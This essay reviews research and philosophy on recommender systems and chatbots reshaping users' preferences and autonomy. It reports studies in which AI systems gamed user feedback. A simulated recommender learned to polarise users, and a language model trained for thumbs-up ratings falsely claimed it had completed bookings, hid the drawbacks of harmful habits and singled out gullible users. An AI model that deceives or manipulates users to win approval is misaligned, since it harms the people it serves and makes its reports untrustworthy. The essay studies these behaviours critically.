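Their explanation is that the algorithm changes which accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. The algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did (11% against 27%) and more from political activists (27% against 22%), and it somewhat favoured conservative posts. People who saw the algorithmic feed then followed more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so the change persists if a user switches back.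 After seven weeks with the algorithm, a participant's chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feed of someone who had never switched.

This helps to explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their attitudes. If most of the influence happens when a person first encounters the algorithm, an experiment that removes it years later would miss it.

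Whether the effects on X persisted is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people before the seven weeks and at the end, but they didn't then switch the newly exposed group back to the chronological feed and survey them again months later. They infer persistence from the accounts people followed and from the lack of change among long-time users of the algorithm who lost it. The table offers some further support. On its three opinion questions, people who switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had been on it all along, as one would expect if most of the effect appears within a few weeks and then lasts.

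The weak point is that people had picked their original feed themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The gap between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger desire for control. Someone who deliberately avoided an algorithm may react to it differently from someone who never thought about it.

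These participants read the posts and pressed "follow" themselves, so they may well endorse their new priorities. Christman would ask whether they would feel alienated from those priorities if they learned that an algorithm had decided which activists they encountered, but the experiment did not test this.

### What a null result can rule out

An experiment may find no effect because the effect is too small for it to detect. Liu and colleagues scored attitudes from 0 for the most liberal answers to 1 for the most conservative, and estimated that three of their YouTube studies had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Nearly all the effects of the slanted list on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the same study of the minimum wage, where a slanted list moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who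 had started with a conservative video by 0.05. An average shift of 0.04 is equivalent to about 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

Across four studies, Liu and colleagues report only minimal changes in attitude. The fourth study went further by assigning people to sequences of videos that either kept the same tone or grew steadily more extreme, though the researchers did not find YouTube's real recommendations growing steadily more extreme. These results are hard to reconcile with the popular story that YouTube's recommendations quickly turn large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists.

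The usual objection is that 23 minutes is too short. Liu and colleagues respond that it is long for their field. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs and found that the median participant spent 101 seconds with the material meant to persuade them. Many of those experiments found clear effects. In one, videos averaging 52 seconds shifted opinions on immigration and welfare.

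That answers the claim that such sessions can't change anybody, but not the claim that small changes add up. Suppose each evening with a feed moves Noreen's attitude by 0.001 on that scale. A single-session experiment that can only detect shifts of 0.03 or more will miss this. If the changes accumulate, a hundred evenings will move her by 0.1, more than three times the smallest shift the experiment could detect. But if half of the effect wears off each day, her total shift will never exceed 0.002. The experiment gives the same result in both cases, so it can't distinguish a serious influence from a trivial one. The X results look more like accumulation, and the Spotify results look more like wearing off.

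Experiments can also miss changes because some outcomes move slowly. In its summary of the X study, the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks while deeper political identities take much longer. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, or a large change in a few people. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups. They also tested topics on which many Americans had made up their minds long before, and opinions on a less familiar subject might be easier to change.

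Longer experiments have problems too, and after a year it would be hard to say what the researchers had tested. In the X study, participants asked to change feeds were somewhat more likely to drop out, and about 15% of those who finished admitted that they had not mostly kept to their assigned feed. A platform can also change its algorithm partway through without telling anyone. Even so, "the effect is too slow to measure" can excuse any null result, so it should count for little unless someone names a result that would refute it.

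### Partners, careers and conversations

Almost all of this evidence concerns films, songs, podcasts, videos and posts. People consume these by the dozen, so experiments can produce results within weeks. Some evidence concerns purchases, but a change in sales doesn't show that preferences changed, since a person can buy a different kettle and still want the same things from it.

The obvious way to test this for partners is to repeat the sitcom experiment with false compatibility scores, which the dating site OkCupid showed to some of its users in 2014. A false score might lead a woman to write to a man she would have passed over, which changes her choice, or to rate their first evening more highly, which changes her stated liking. To show that the score had changed what she wants in a man, a researcher would have to find that she looked for similar men after it was removed. Unlike a sitcom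 rating, a compatibility score can also make itself true, because two people who expect to get on may try harder and get on as a result.

The evidence helps least with career choices. None of the experiments on media, ratings or sales measures what kind of work people want. An experiment on career advice would take years, because people choose careers only a few times in their lives, and participants would have to accept partly randomized advice. Findings about media also transfer badly to careers. People deliberate more over a career than over a click, which might protect them from a recommender's influence, but they have fewer chances to learn from mistakes, which might make them more vulnerable to it.

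The experiments on feeds also miss a chatbot's new ability to give reasons and answer objections. A feed influences people mostly through the list it offers. The YouTube studies contain a hint that this difference matters. Moderates changed their opinions somewhat depending on whether the researchers first gave them a liberal or a conservative video. The slanted list of recommendations had almost no effect, while the estimated effects of the first video were two or three times the smallest effect of the list that the studies could reliably detect.

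Noreen's chatbot has been bringing up teaching for months in conversations about her job. This is more like sending her a message than showing her a list of options, so the weak results for recommendation lists give her little reassurance. To settle the question, researchers could have a chatbot bring up teaching with half of a large group of people and never mention it to the rest, then withdraw the chatbot and ask everyone a year or two later what work they want to do.

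## When does a recommender gain by changing its user's tastes?

Noreen's chatbot could bring up teaching for months without anyone at the company meaning to change what she wants. This can happen because some training methods reward software for changing its users' tastes, since users with certain tastes bring in more views or higher ratings. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry about recommender systems in 2019, and researchers have since worked out when it applies, mostly with mathematics and simulated users.

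### Ten documentaries or ten clips

Suppose that at each step a platform can show Noreen either a documentary or a clip of strangers quarrelling, and it counts how many of these videos she watches. The probability that she watches a documentary is always 0.6. The probability that she watches a clip starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 each time the platform shows her one, up to 0.9. These invented numbers give the following expected views.

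| Step | Chance she watches a documentary | Chance she watches a clip | Total so far, documentaries only | Total so far, clips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Clips catch up with documentaries at step five and are ahead from step six. If the platform trains its system only to get the next view, the system compares 0.6 with 0.4 and shows a documentary. Noreen's tastes don't change, so the system makes the same choice every time and she never sees a clip.

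If the platform instead trains the system to get the most views over all ten steps, the best strategy is to show clips from the start, even though this loses views on the first two steps. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and comes to favour those that lead to the most reward over time. The software can learn this strategy without being told that tastes can change, as long as it finds that people who see clips early watch more later.

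Whether the change lasts matters more than its size. If each clip raised the probability by only 0.01, clips would draw level at step 41, which someone could reach in a single evening of short videos. If the effect wore off so fast that the probability never got above 0.6, clips would never draw level. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for a person with two possible tastes who can't go back to the old one. If the new taste yields more reward per step than the old one ever could, every best strategy over a long enough period changes the person's taste.

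### Old taste or new taste?

The platform does better with 7.5 views than with 6.0, but that doesn't settle which is better for Noreen. If the chance that she watches an item roughly measures how much she likes it, the answer depends on whether we judge by her tastes before or after the recommender changed them.

| Standard | Ten documentaries | Ten clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the start (clips 0.4) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
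| Her taste at each step | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Her taste at the end (clips 0.9) | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Engineers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the software searches for the one with the highest expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, so engineers don't have to decide whose taste counts.

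Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with the person. They define a dynamic reward Markov decision process as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. T gives the probability of each next state and each next θ after an action. R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. In the example, θ is Noreen's chance of watching a clip. Under T, θ rises by 0.1 whenever she sees a clip, and R_θ is the chance that she watches the item on her screen.

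They call such a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. If the system maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, it gains from showing him conspiracy theories once it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would at first want the system never to show them, but after the change he would want it always to.

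Most readers will trust the original Bob, but the numbers give no reason to, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Suppose the system recommends jazz concerts instead of quarrel clips, and its user is not Noreen but Daniel, who hoped to come to love jazz. He also starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.9, but the system has helped him by changing his tastes.

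### Estimate, compare, penalise

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before releasing a recommender, a platform should use a three-step method to work out how it would change people.

1. The platform estimates the shift. It trains a model on records of which items people saw and which they chose. The model infers each person's preferences, predicts her next choice from them, adds that choice to her history and repeats, which simulates how her preferences would develop under a recommender she has never used.
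2. It compares the result with a baseline of "safe" shifts. One baseline is the person's initial preferences. Another is how her preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random, which the researchers call natural preference shifts.
3. It penalises the excess, by training the recommender to score well by the baseline preferences as well as by the person's current ones.

The simplest penalty for Noreen's feed would be proportional to how far her taste has moved by the end of the period. Ten clips move it by 0.5 and bring 1.5 extra views, so at a penalty of 3 per unit of shift, clips and documentaries score equally, and at a higher penalty documentaries score better. But the penalty per unit has to grow with the length of the period. Over twenty steps, clips would get 16.5 views and documentaries 12.0, so it would take a penalty of 9 per unit to make them equal. The penalty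 applies once, while the change in taste adds views at every later step.

The 2022 method avoids this problem by applying the baseline at every step. If the system also earns credit, with weight w, for how well each item matches Noreen's initial taste, ten documentaries score 6.0 + 6.0w and ten clips score 7.5 + 4.0w. Documentaries score higher if w is above 0.75, and a weight of 1.5 is enough for a period of any length.

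Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they represented as angles. All the users started near 130 degrees. Users with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The table gives average scores for three of the recommenders.

| Engagement judged by | Trained for the next step | Trained for the long term | Long term, with penalty |
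|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for the long term got the most engagement but had no value to its users, judged by their original preferences. The penalty corrected this, but engagement fell by about 30%. The researchers describe that drop as slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

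These scores assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no platform has. A model trained only on observed choices still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the score of the most harmful one. It gave the unpenalised recommender 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08. The researchers also chose a setting in which changing users would benefit the recommender, and wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

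### Eight standards for a changing person

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues asked which preferences an AI system should serve if people's preferences change, and compared eight answers. The third column below applies each answer to Noreen, assuming that without the recommender she would have watched documentaries and kept her old taste.

| Standard | What it maximises | Choice for Noreen | Weakness |
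|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step, judged by her taste at that step | Clips | Often rewards changing her |
| Final | Every step, judged by her taste at the end | Clips | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| Initial | Every step, judged by her taste at the start | Documentaries | Can lock her into old tastes |
| Natural shifts | Every step, judged by the taste she would have had without the system | Documentaries | Gives up on improving her tastes beyond that |
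| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, but only if her tastes develop as they would have without the system | Documentaries | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The next step only | Documentaries | Less capable, and can still gain from influence |
| Privileged | Every step, judged by the one "correct" taste | Depends on the taste | Somebody has to decide which taste is correct |
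| Unambiguous desirability | Only policies that every taste she could have rates at least as highly as no system | Documentaries | Often leaves only doing nothing |

Five of the eight standards protect Noreen from the clips. Under the same five, a recommender would offer Daniel whatever he already liked and keep him from jazz, so a designer can't apply any one of them to everybody.

Judging a recommender by its user's initial preferences can even lead the user to lose those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him while he was miserable. A chatbot that served Noreen's wish to teach could do the same to her if she turned out to hate classrooms.

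The final standard, which judges outcomes by the user's final tastes, matters most for chatbots. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues note that this resembles the final standard, because the person rates the answer after it has affected her. Flattery can therefore raise the rating within a single exchange.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of alignment for AI systems whose users' preferences can change. It concludes that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. It still gives a reason for cautious optimism, which is that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

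### What simulated systems learned

A few simulations, published between 2020 and 2024, tested whether software picks up these incentives by itself. They used small models and simplified users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a news feed that made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained it by reinforcement learning on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. They built in one rule about how users change: seeing an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on her own side's articles, a polarising effect that real experiments had found.

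With a left-wing user, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing her centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed her politics. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. From then on it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but it couldn't polarise the centrist, so it catered to her existing tastes. The system used the same strategy with users it had not encountered in training.

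However, a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system kept learning to polarise people when it could have got about as many clicks without doing so. The result also means that polarising people brought the system few extra clicks, even in a simulation whose rules allowed polarisation.

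Training a system only for the next step removes the danger in Noreen's example, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this safeguard can fail. They distinguish between an incentive that is present, because influencing users would improve the score, and one that is hidden, because the training method doesn't let the software find it. In their test, software could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. They trained it only on its score in the current round, and it correctly learned not to make the trade.

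Then they trained many copies in parallel and added an outer process that regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Now the software often made the sacrifice, because copies that had done so earlier had higher scores when the outer process compared them. In a simulated news recommender, the outer process made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Rotating the copies between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

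A company could produce a similar effect without any such algorithm if it trained each version of its feed to predict the next click but kept the versions whose users were most active a month later. Its managers would then be acting as the outer process.

A recommender can also change tastes without gaining from it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that treats tastes as fixed even though its recommendations change them. Under some conditions it still learned what people liked, but versions that mostly repeated past successes could polarise their users. Shortening the planning period wouldn't help, since the system doesn't plan ahead, but trying more new items might.

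A recommender sometimes gains from influence immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait gets the next click but later loses the platform the user's trust, so a system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

Chatbots can gain from influencing users just as quickly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to get a thumbs-up from simulated users in conversations of one or two exchanges. When the model couldn't complete a booking, it learned to claim that it had or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users enjoyed the experience and then gave better ratings.

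In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users gullible enough to reward encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged their habits, but advised everybody else properly. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this. Adding safety training, or having another model filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings and produced subtler manipulation in others.

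The researchers admit that parts of the study are unrealistic, including the users who enjoy every harmful choice. Most of the results also concern users' approval rather than changes in their tastes, since the gullible users already wanted to indulge the habit. The smoking case comes closest to changing what someone wants.

### How well do real platforms fit?

The ranking formula in the first section scores one item for one person at one moment, so it resembles the system that kept showing Noreen documentaries. But platforms have been moving towards optimizing over longer periods. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work by YouTube and Meta, and Kasirzadeh and Evans reported that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. TikTok emphasizes retention, which is also a long-term goal. YouTube explored longer periods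 partly to avoid clickbait. Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead today's feeds are optimized.

The incentive also depends on whether the change in tastes lasts, because a platform gains little if they quickly drift back. Experiments on real users have had mixed results. Podcast listening drifted back after the Spotify test, while the effects of X's algorithm apparently persisted.

Even when a change in tastes lasts, the gain from it must be large enough for the software to detect among millions of items and noisy data. Better predictions are an easier way to get more views. It is well established that the incentive can exist, but no one has proven that any platform's feed has learned to change its users' tastes for profit. Chatbots trained on their users' ratings seem to fit the theory better. Carroll and colleagues list both clickbait and chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users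 as influences already seen in practice.

### Shifted compared with what?

To penalise a shift, a platform needs a baseline, and people can reasonably dispute each candidate.

Using initial preferences as the baseline makes the result depend on when measurement starts. If a platform first records Noreen's tastes after a year of quarrel clips, it will treat 0.9 as her original preference and protect it. This baseline also penalizes every change in her tastes, including the ones she chose.

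Random recommendations shift preferences towards whatever is common in the platform's catalogue. If half the items are quarrel clips, ten random recommendations would raise Noreen's chance of watching a clip from 0.4 to about 0.84 on average. If only one item in ten were a clip, the baseline would be about 0.5. With the 0.84 baseline, a penalty of 3 per unit of distance would cut the score for ten clips only from 7.5 to 7.3, but the score for ten documentaries from 6.0 to 4.7, which would push the platform towards the clips. Carroll and colleagues chose random recommendations as a practical stand-in for a person who could consider everything available, and admit that no platform can observe such a person.

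A third option is to ask how Noreen would have changed without the system. But without it she might have watched television, listened to her snobbish sister or picked a different app, and each would have shaped her differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline is hard to define and argue that designers should be more cautious the harder it is to define.

Krueger and colleagues point out a further problem with all these penalties. Removing a system's incentive to change someone is different from giving it an incentive to keep her the same. The penalties do the second, so a system would do better by hiding a good argument that might change Noreen's mind.

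### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no baseline can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because the difference lies in what the person thinks of the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, much like a second-order desire. Ashton and Franklin also discuss wishes about future tastes. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, to stop missing out on mushroom dishes. People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Someone may be happy to learn to like mushrooms by cooking them but object if an app wears down her dislike without her agreement.

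Noreen and Daniel have identical numbers but different meta-preferences, which the mathematics leaves out. Noreen would reject a taste for quarrels, while Daniel would welcome a taste for jazz. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score events and not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest extending it to do so.

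Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a person's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred. A user who learned that the system had classified her as a fan of 1970s musicals could say that this was a passing phase.

The proposal depends on predicting how a given item will change a given person, which researchers have done only with simulated users. Few people use the controls they already have, so occasionally asking users about a kind of content would probably work better than warning them before every video. Noreen, for example, could answer a question about quarrel clips in ten seconds.

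A harder problem is that a system can change meta-preferences too, as Ashton and Franklin concede. They say meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though events such as a serious illness can change them. But a platform that needed Noreen's consent to show her clips would have a reason to make her comfortable with the clips first.

The platform could instead record a user's wishes at the start and stick to them, but this brings back the problem of relying on initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it may be holding her to a wish she has good reason to drop. If it agrees, a company that profits from her orders has a reason to persuade her to abandon the wish.

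## Can a person hand over choices and still direct their own life?

When Alice told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, she chose to give up some of her later choices. Noreen could do the same on a larger scale. She could let an agent buy her laptop, spend her evenings on whatever the feed shows her, meet whichever man the dating app ranks highest and apply for whatever training the chatbot suggests. Whether she would still be directing her life depends partly on whether directing a life means making its choices or only deciding who or what makes them.

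Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma. If people make every decision themselves, the complexity of modern life may overwhelm them, and they lose agency. If they rely on AI systems, whoever controls those systems arranges their choices, and they may lose autonomy. Some philosophers would say the loss of autonomy is avoidable, because handing over a choice can itself be an autonomous act.

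### Deciding who decides

Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as a second-order capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or change them, so it doesn't require a person to make any particular number of decisions. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he holds that someone who wants to do whatever his doctor orders can be as autonomous as someone who wants to assess the orders himself. He also treats autonomy as a feature of a whole way of living that can be judged only over a long period, so we can learn almost nothing about a person's autonomy from one delegated purchase.

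Dworkin argues that more choice is not always better. Weighing options takes time and effort, and a new option brings responsibility. If Noreen could have picked any of forty laptops, she is responsible if she picks a bad one. Other people may also press her to use an option she would have been happier without.

In *Second-Order Agency*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) distinguishes first-order agency, making one's own choices, from second-order agency, deciding whether and when to make them. Choosing can be a great benefit, but when it is a great burden, a person may sensibly pass the choice to a doctor, an employer, a regulator or an algorithm. If an institution makes her choose anyway, it overrides her decision not to choose, which Sunstein calls "choice-requiring paternalism".

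Suppose Noreen asks her agent to buy any decent laptop, and it won't do so until she has compared five. Its designers may mean to respect her autonomy, but they are overriding her decision to spend the evening on something else. The draft Digital Fairness Act largely avoids this mistake by letting consumers decide how often an agent must ask them. It also requires an agent with a conflict of interest to always ask. That rule looks like choice-requiring paternalism, but there is a good reason for it: Noreen agreed to an agent that works for her, and a seller's commission changes that arrangement.

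Dworkin's standard is stricter than Sunstein's. Under Sunstein's definition, Noreen exercises second-order agency when she taps "never ask me" on a setup screen, even if she only wants the screen to go away. Dworkin would also consider whether she can step back from the arrangement, judge it and change it. The feed does badly by both standards, because she never decided to leave her evenings to it and she wishes it showed her different things.

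### Would anything be missing?

Mikhail Valdman's "Outsourcing Self-Government" (*Ethics*, 2010) questions whether running one's own life has any value in itself. In its invented example, a trustworthy service knows what Noreen cares about at least as well as she does, and makes all her important decisions by those values. The service never takes a commission, and it reverses a decision whenever she objects. By her own standards, her life goes better than if she had run it herself.

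Many people feel that something is still missing, but it is hard to say what. The example rules out the risk of betrayal. She might get out of practice at deciding, but that harms her only if she will need to decide later. She might miss the fun of choosing, but many choices are no fun, and she could keep the ones she enjoys. If nothing else is missing, running her own life is valuable only for what it brings her, and a good enough service could provide that.

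One reply is that choosing is part of what is valuable in certain relationships and projects, so a service that took over those choices would give a person something different. A man may be glad that Noreen picked him, and he would be less glad to learn that a service had picked him for her, however well it knew her. This doesn't show that self-government is valuable in general.

In Joseph Raz's theory of authority, a person has good reason to follow someone else's directions if she will act better by following them than by relying on her own judgment. A patient may do well to follow a doctor, for example. Raz adds that this holds only where getting the matter right is more important than deciding for oneself. In some matters, a person does better to decide for herself, even if she gets it wrong and someone else would have got it right.

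The condition doesn't specify which matters these are, and people will disagree about that. It also applies only when somebody's direction replaces a person's own judgment. Noreen can ask the chatbot about teaching, weigh its answer and then decide, without giving up her own judgment. If career choices fall under the condition, she would breach it by treating the chatbot's conclusion as a reason to stop thinking.

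In "Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement" (2020), C. Thi Nguyen considers why people who want their judgments of art to be correct still think they should reach those judgments themselves and not copy an expert, who is more likely to be right. Nguyen compares appreciating art to playing a game, in which players try to win but often play for the sake of playing. Someone watching a documentary likewise tries to judge it correctly, but the value lies in looking, comparing and interpreting, which she would skip if she copied an expert's verdict.

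This objection doesn't rule out recommender systems. A feed that picks Noreen's documentary leaves the watching and judging to her. The predicted star rating beside the film is more of a problem, since people's own ratings move towards the predictions they see, and she gets a verdict before the viewing that was supposed to produce it. The objection also doesn't apply to delegating the choice of laptop, because hardly anyone buys a laptop to enjoy forming an opinion about it.

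### Choice engines

In *Brave New World*, Sunstein (2025) argues that software he calls "choice engines" could greatly increase people's welfare by making up for missing information and correcting common biases, while leaving people free to choose. He is especially interested in choices that leave people worse off later. Suppose one laptop costs $600 and lasts three years, and another costs $750 and lasts five. The first costs $200 a year and the second $150, but a buyer who looks only at the price tag will pick the first. A choice engine would put the $750 laptop at the top, explain why, and still let her buy either.

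Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, draws on the tradition of John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because people know their own circumstances best. He accepts that self-interested or badly informed people could use choice engines to exploit the biases the engines are meant to correct, and he wants legal safeguards against this. But he thinks engines that respect differences between people, partly by personalising their advice, would make life freer.

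Brendan McCord's Cosmos Institute essay, *Brave New Nudge*, attacks the safe version of the idea, arguing that choice engines are dangerous because they work. Mill said that people know their own affairs best, but he also held that perception and judgment grow only through use, like muscles. Sunstein remarks that in *On Liberty* "the words" are "epistemic, but the music is romantic", and McCord complains that Sunstein then uses only the epistemic argument. If choosing matters because it makes people better at choosing, an engine that knows more than they do doesn't weaken the case for letting them choose.

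McCord distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which is setting the standards by which one decides what to want. A recommendation engine can increase agency while reducing autonomy. This explains part of his disagreement with Sunstein, who thinks people keep their autonomy when they remain free to choose. The distinction also makes McCord's view of autonomy more demanding than Dworkin's, because a person must keep exercising her judgment, not just approve of an arrangement in which she doesn't.

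McCord has two main arguments against the engines, and the more convincing one concerns bias. An engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, so somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose Noreen wants the $600 laptop so she can spend the other $150 on a holiday this summer. The engine might class this as short-sighted. She might say that at 41, with her mother getting older, this summer matters more to her than some saving in four years' time. If she accepts the engine's recommendations often enough, she will come to see her old reasons as mistakes, and the change will feel like improvement. McCord calls this "constitutional drift".

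An engine could avoid much of this by showing her both costs per year and asking whether she has a use for the money now. That would be closer to giving information than to correcting her. Sunstein's insistence that people care about different things also supports this approach, though questions about every possible bias would soon become as tiring as making the choice.

McCord's other argument is that dependence reinforces itself. Suppose Noreen picks well seven times in ten on her own and the engine picks well eight times, so she sensibly defers to it. After some years without practice, she picks well only five times in ten. Deferring now gets her three extra good choices in every ten instead of one, so she has even less reason to overrule the engine, though she still can whenever she likes. Her results will look excellent throughout. McCord expects people with strong habits of deliberation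 to treat engines as tools and everybody else to defer to them, which would widen an inequality that few people measure.

This depends on how far the loss of skill spreads. If Noreen only gets worse at picking laptops, it hardly matters, as long as she always has an engine. McCord needs the stronger claim that she gets worse at judging what is worth wanting, and his evidence doesn't show this. He cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on a later exam without it. They lost some skill in mathematics, which the software had been doing for them. In the same experiment, students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so much depends on how the software is designed.

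### When the doing matters

John Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* offers a more practical way to sort the cases. Its main test is whether a task is valuable mainly for its result or mainly for the activity itself. Danaher wrote when Siri and Cortana were the leading assistants, but the test is still useful.

The case for delegating goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army should save for decisive moments. An assistant that handles trivial matters should leave people free to think more about important ones. The writer Nicholas Carr replies that people who hand over their thinking lose the ability to do it. In an experiment he cites, people solved a river-crossing puzzle faster with on-screen prompts, but those who had worked without prompts did better in the long run and remembered the solution better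 eight months later.

Danaher accepts that such losses of skill happen but denies that they always matter. For example, he is bad at keeping track of his spending and finds it extremely boring. His bank now does it for him, and he saves more. His ability to budget may be declining, but he only wanted the result. Losing access to the service would be a problem, so he also considers how likely that is. When the value of a task lies in doing it, or the assistant might become unavailable, he thinks people should probably keep up the skill themselves.

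His treatment of autonomy uses three conditions that he takes from Raz. These are separate from Raz's condition about deciding for oneself.

- *The choice must rest on reasons that the person can understand.* An assistant's workings may be opaque, but she may still have understandable reasons for trusting it. A serious problem arises only if she defers without thinking at all.
- *She must have an adequate range of good options.* Here an assistant can help by narrowing a long list.
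- *She must be free from coercion and manipulation.* This condition worries Danaher most, since an assistant can keep rearranging what she sees as it learns what works on her.

Even so, Danaher doesn't think that assistants threaten autonomy in some wholly new way, because churches, states and custom have always arranged people's choices, often more restrictively. He advises avoiding an assistant when there are few options and its maker's motives are objectionable, using one freely when there are many options and the motives are unobjectionable, and thinking harder in between. The dating app falls in between because it has thousands of profiles to sort, but its company may earn more while Noreen stays single.

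He also tells people not to feel helpless, since nobody else can correct a person's judgment about whether a choice has made her happy. That is good advice about the quarrel clips, which Noreen can see are making her miserable, but it helps less with the laptops her assistant never showed her.

Messages between people are the hardest cases for Danaher. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who has criticised apps that send affectionate texts automatically, argues that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. Danaher agrees, but says that a text saying the sender has arrived safely only has to be true. He adds that people often say "I love you too" without thinking, and few object to that, so critics of the apps need to explain why one kind of automatic affection is worse than the other.

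An opening message on a dating app is somewhere between the two. It is meant to start a conversation, and a clumsy writer may fairly want help with it. But the man who receives it will probably take it as a sign of what Noreen is like and how carefully she read his profile. If the chatbot wrote it from a summary, he is mistaken about both. Danaher's rule against deceptive uses would exclude such a message, though it would allow her to ask for help wording something she had noticed herself.

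### What people will give up to keep a choice

Philosophers disagree about whether choosing is valuable in itself, but economists can measure whether people act as if it were. In "The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights" (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz let each participant run a project herself or hand it to a partner. She stated the minimum effort the partner would have to put in before she would hand it over. This gave the researchers two gambles that she treated as equally good, one with control and one without. They then asked how much guaranteed money each gamble was worth to her when neither involved control. If she said $10 for the gamble that had come with control and $12 for the other, she must have wanted an extra $2 to make up for losing control. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

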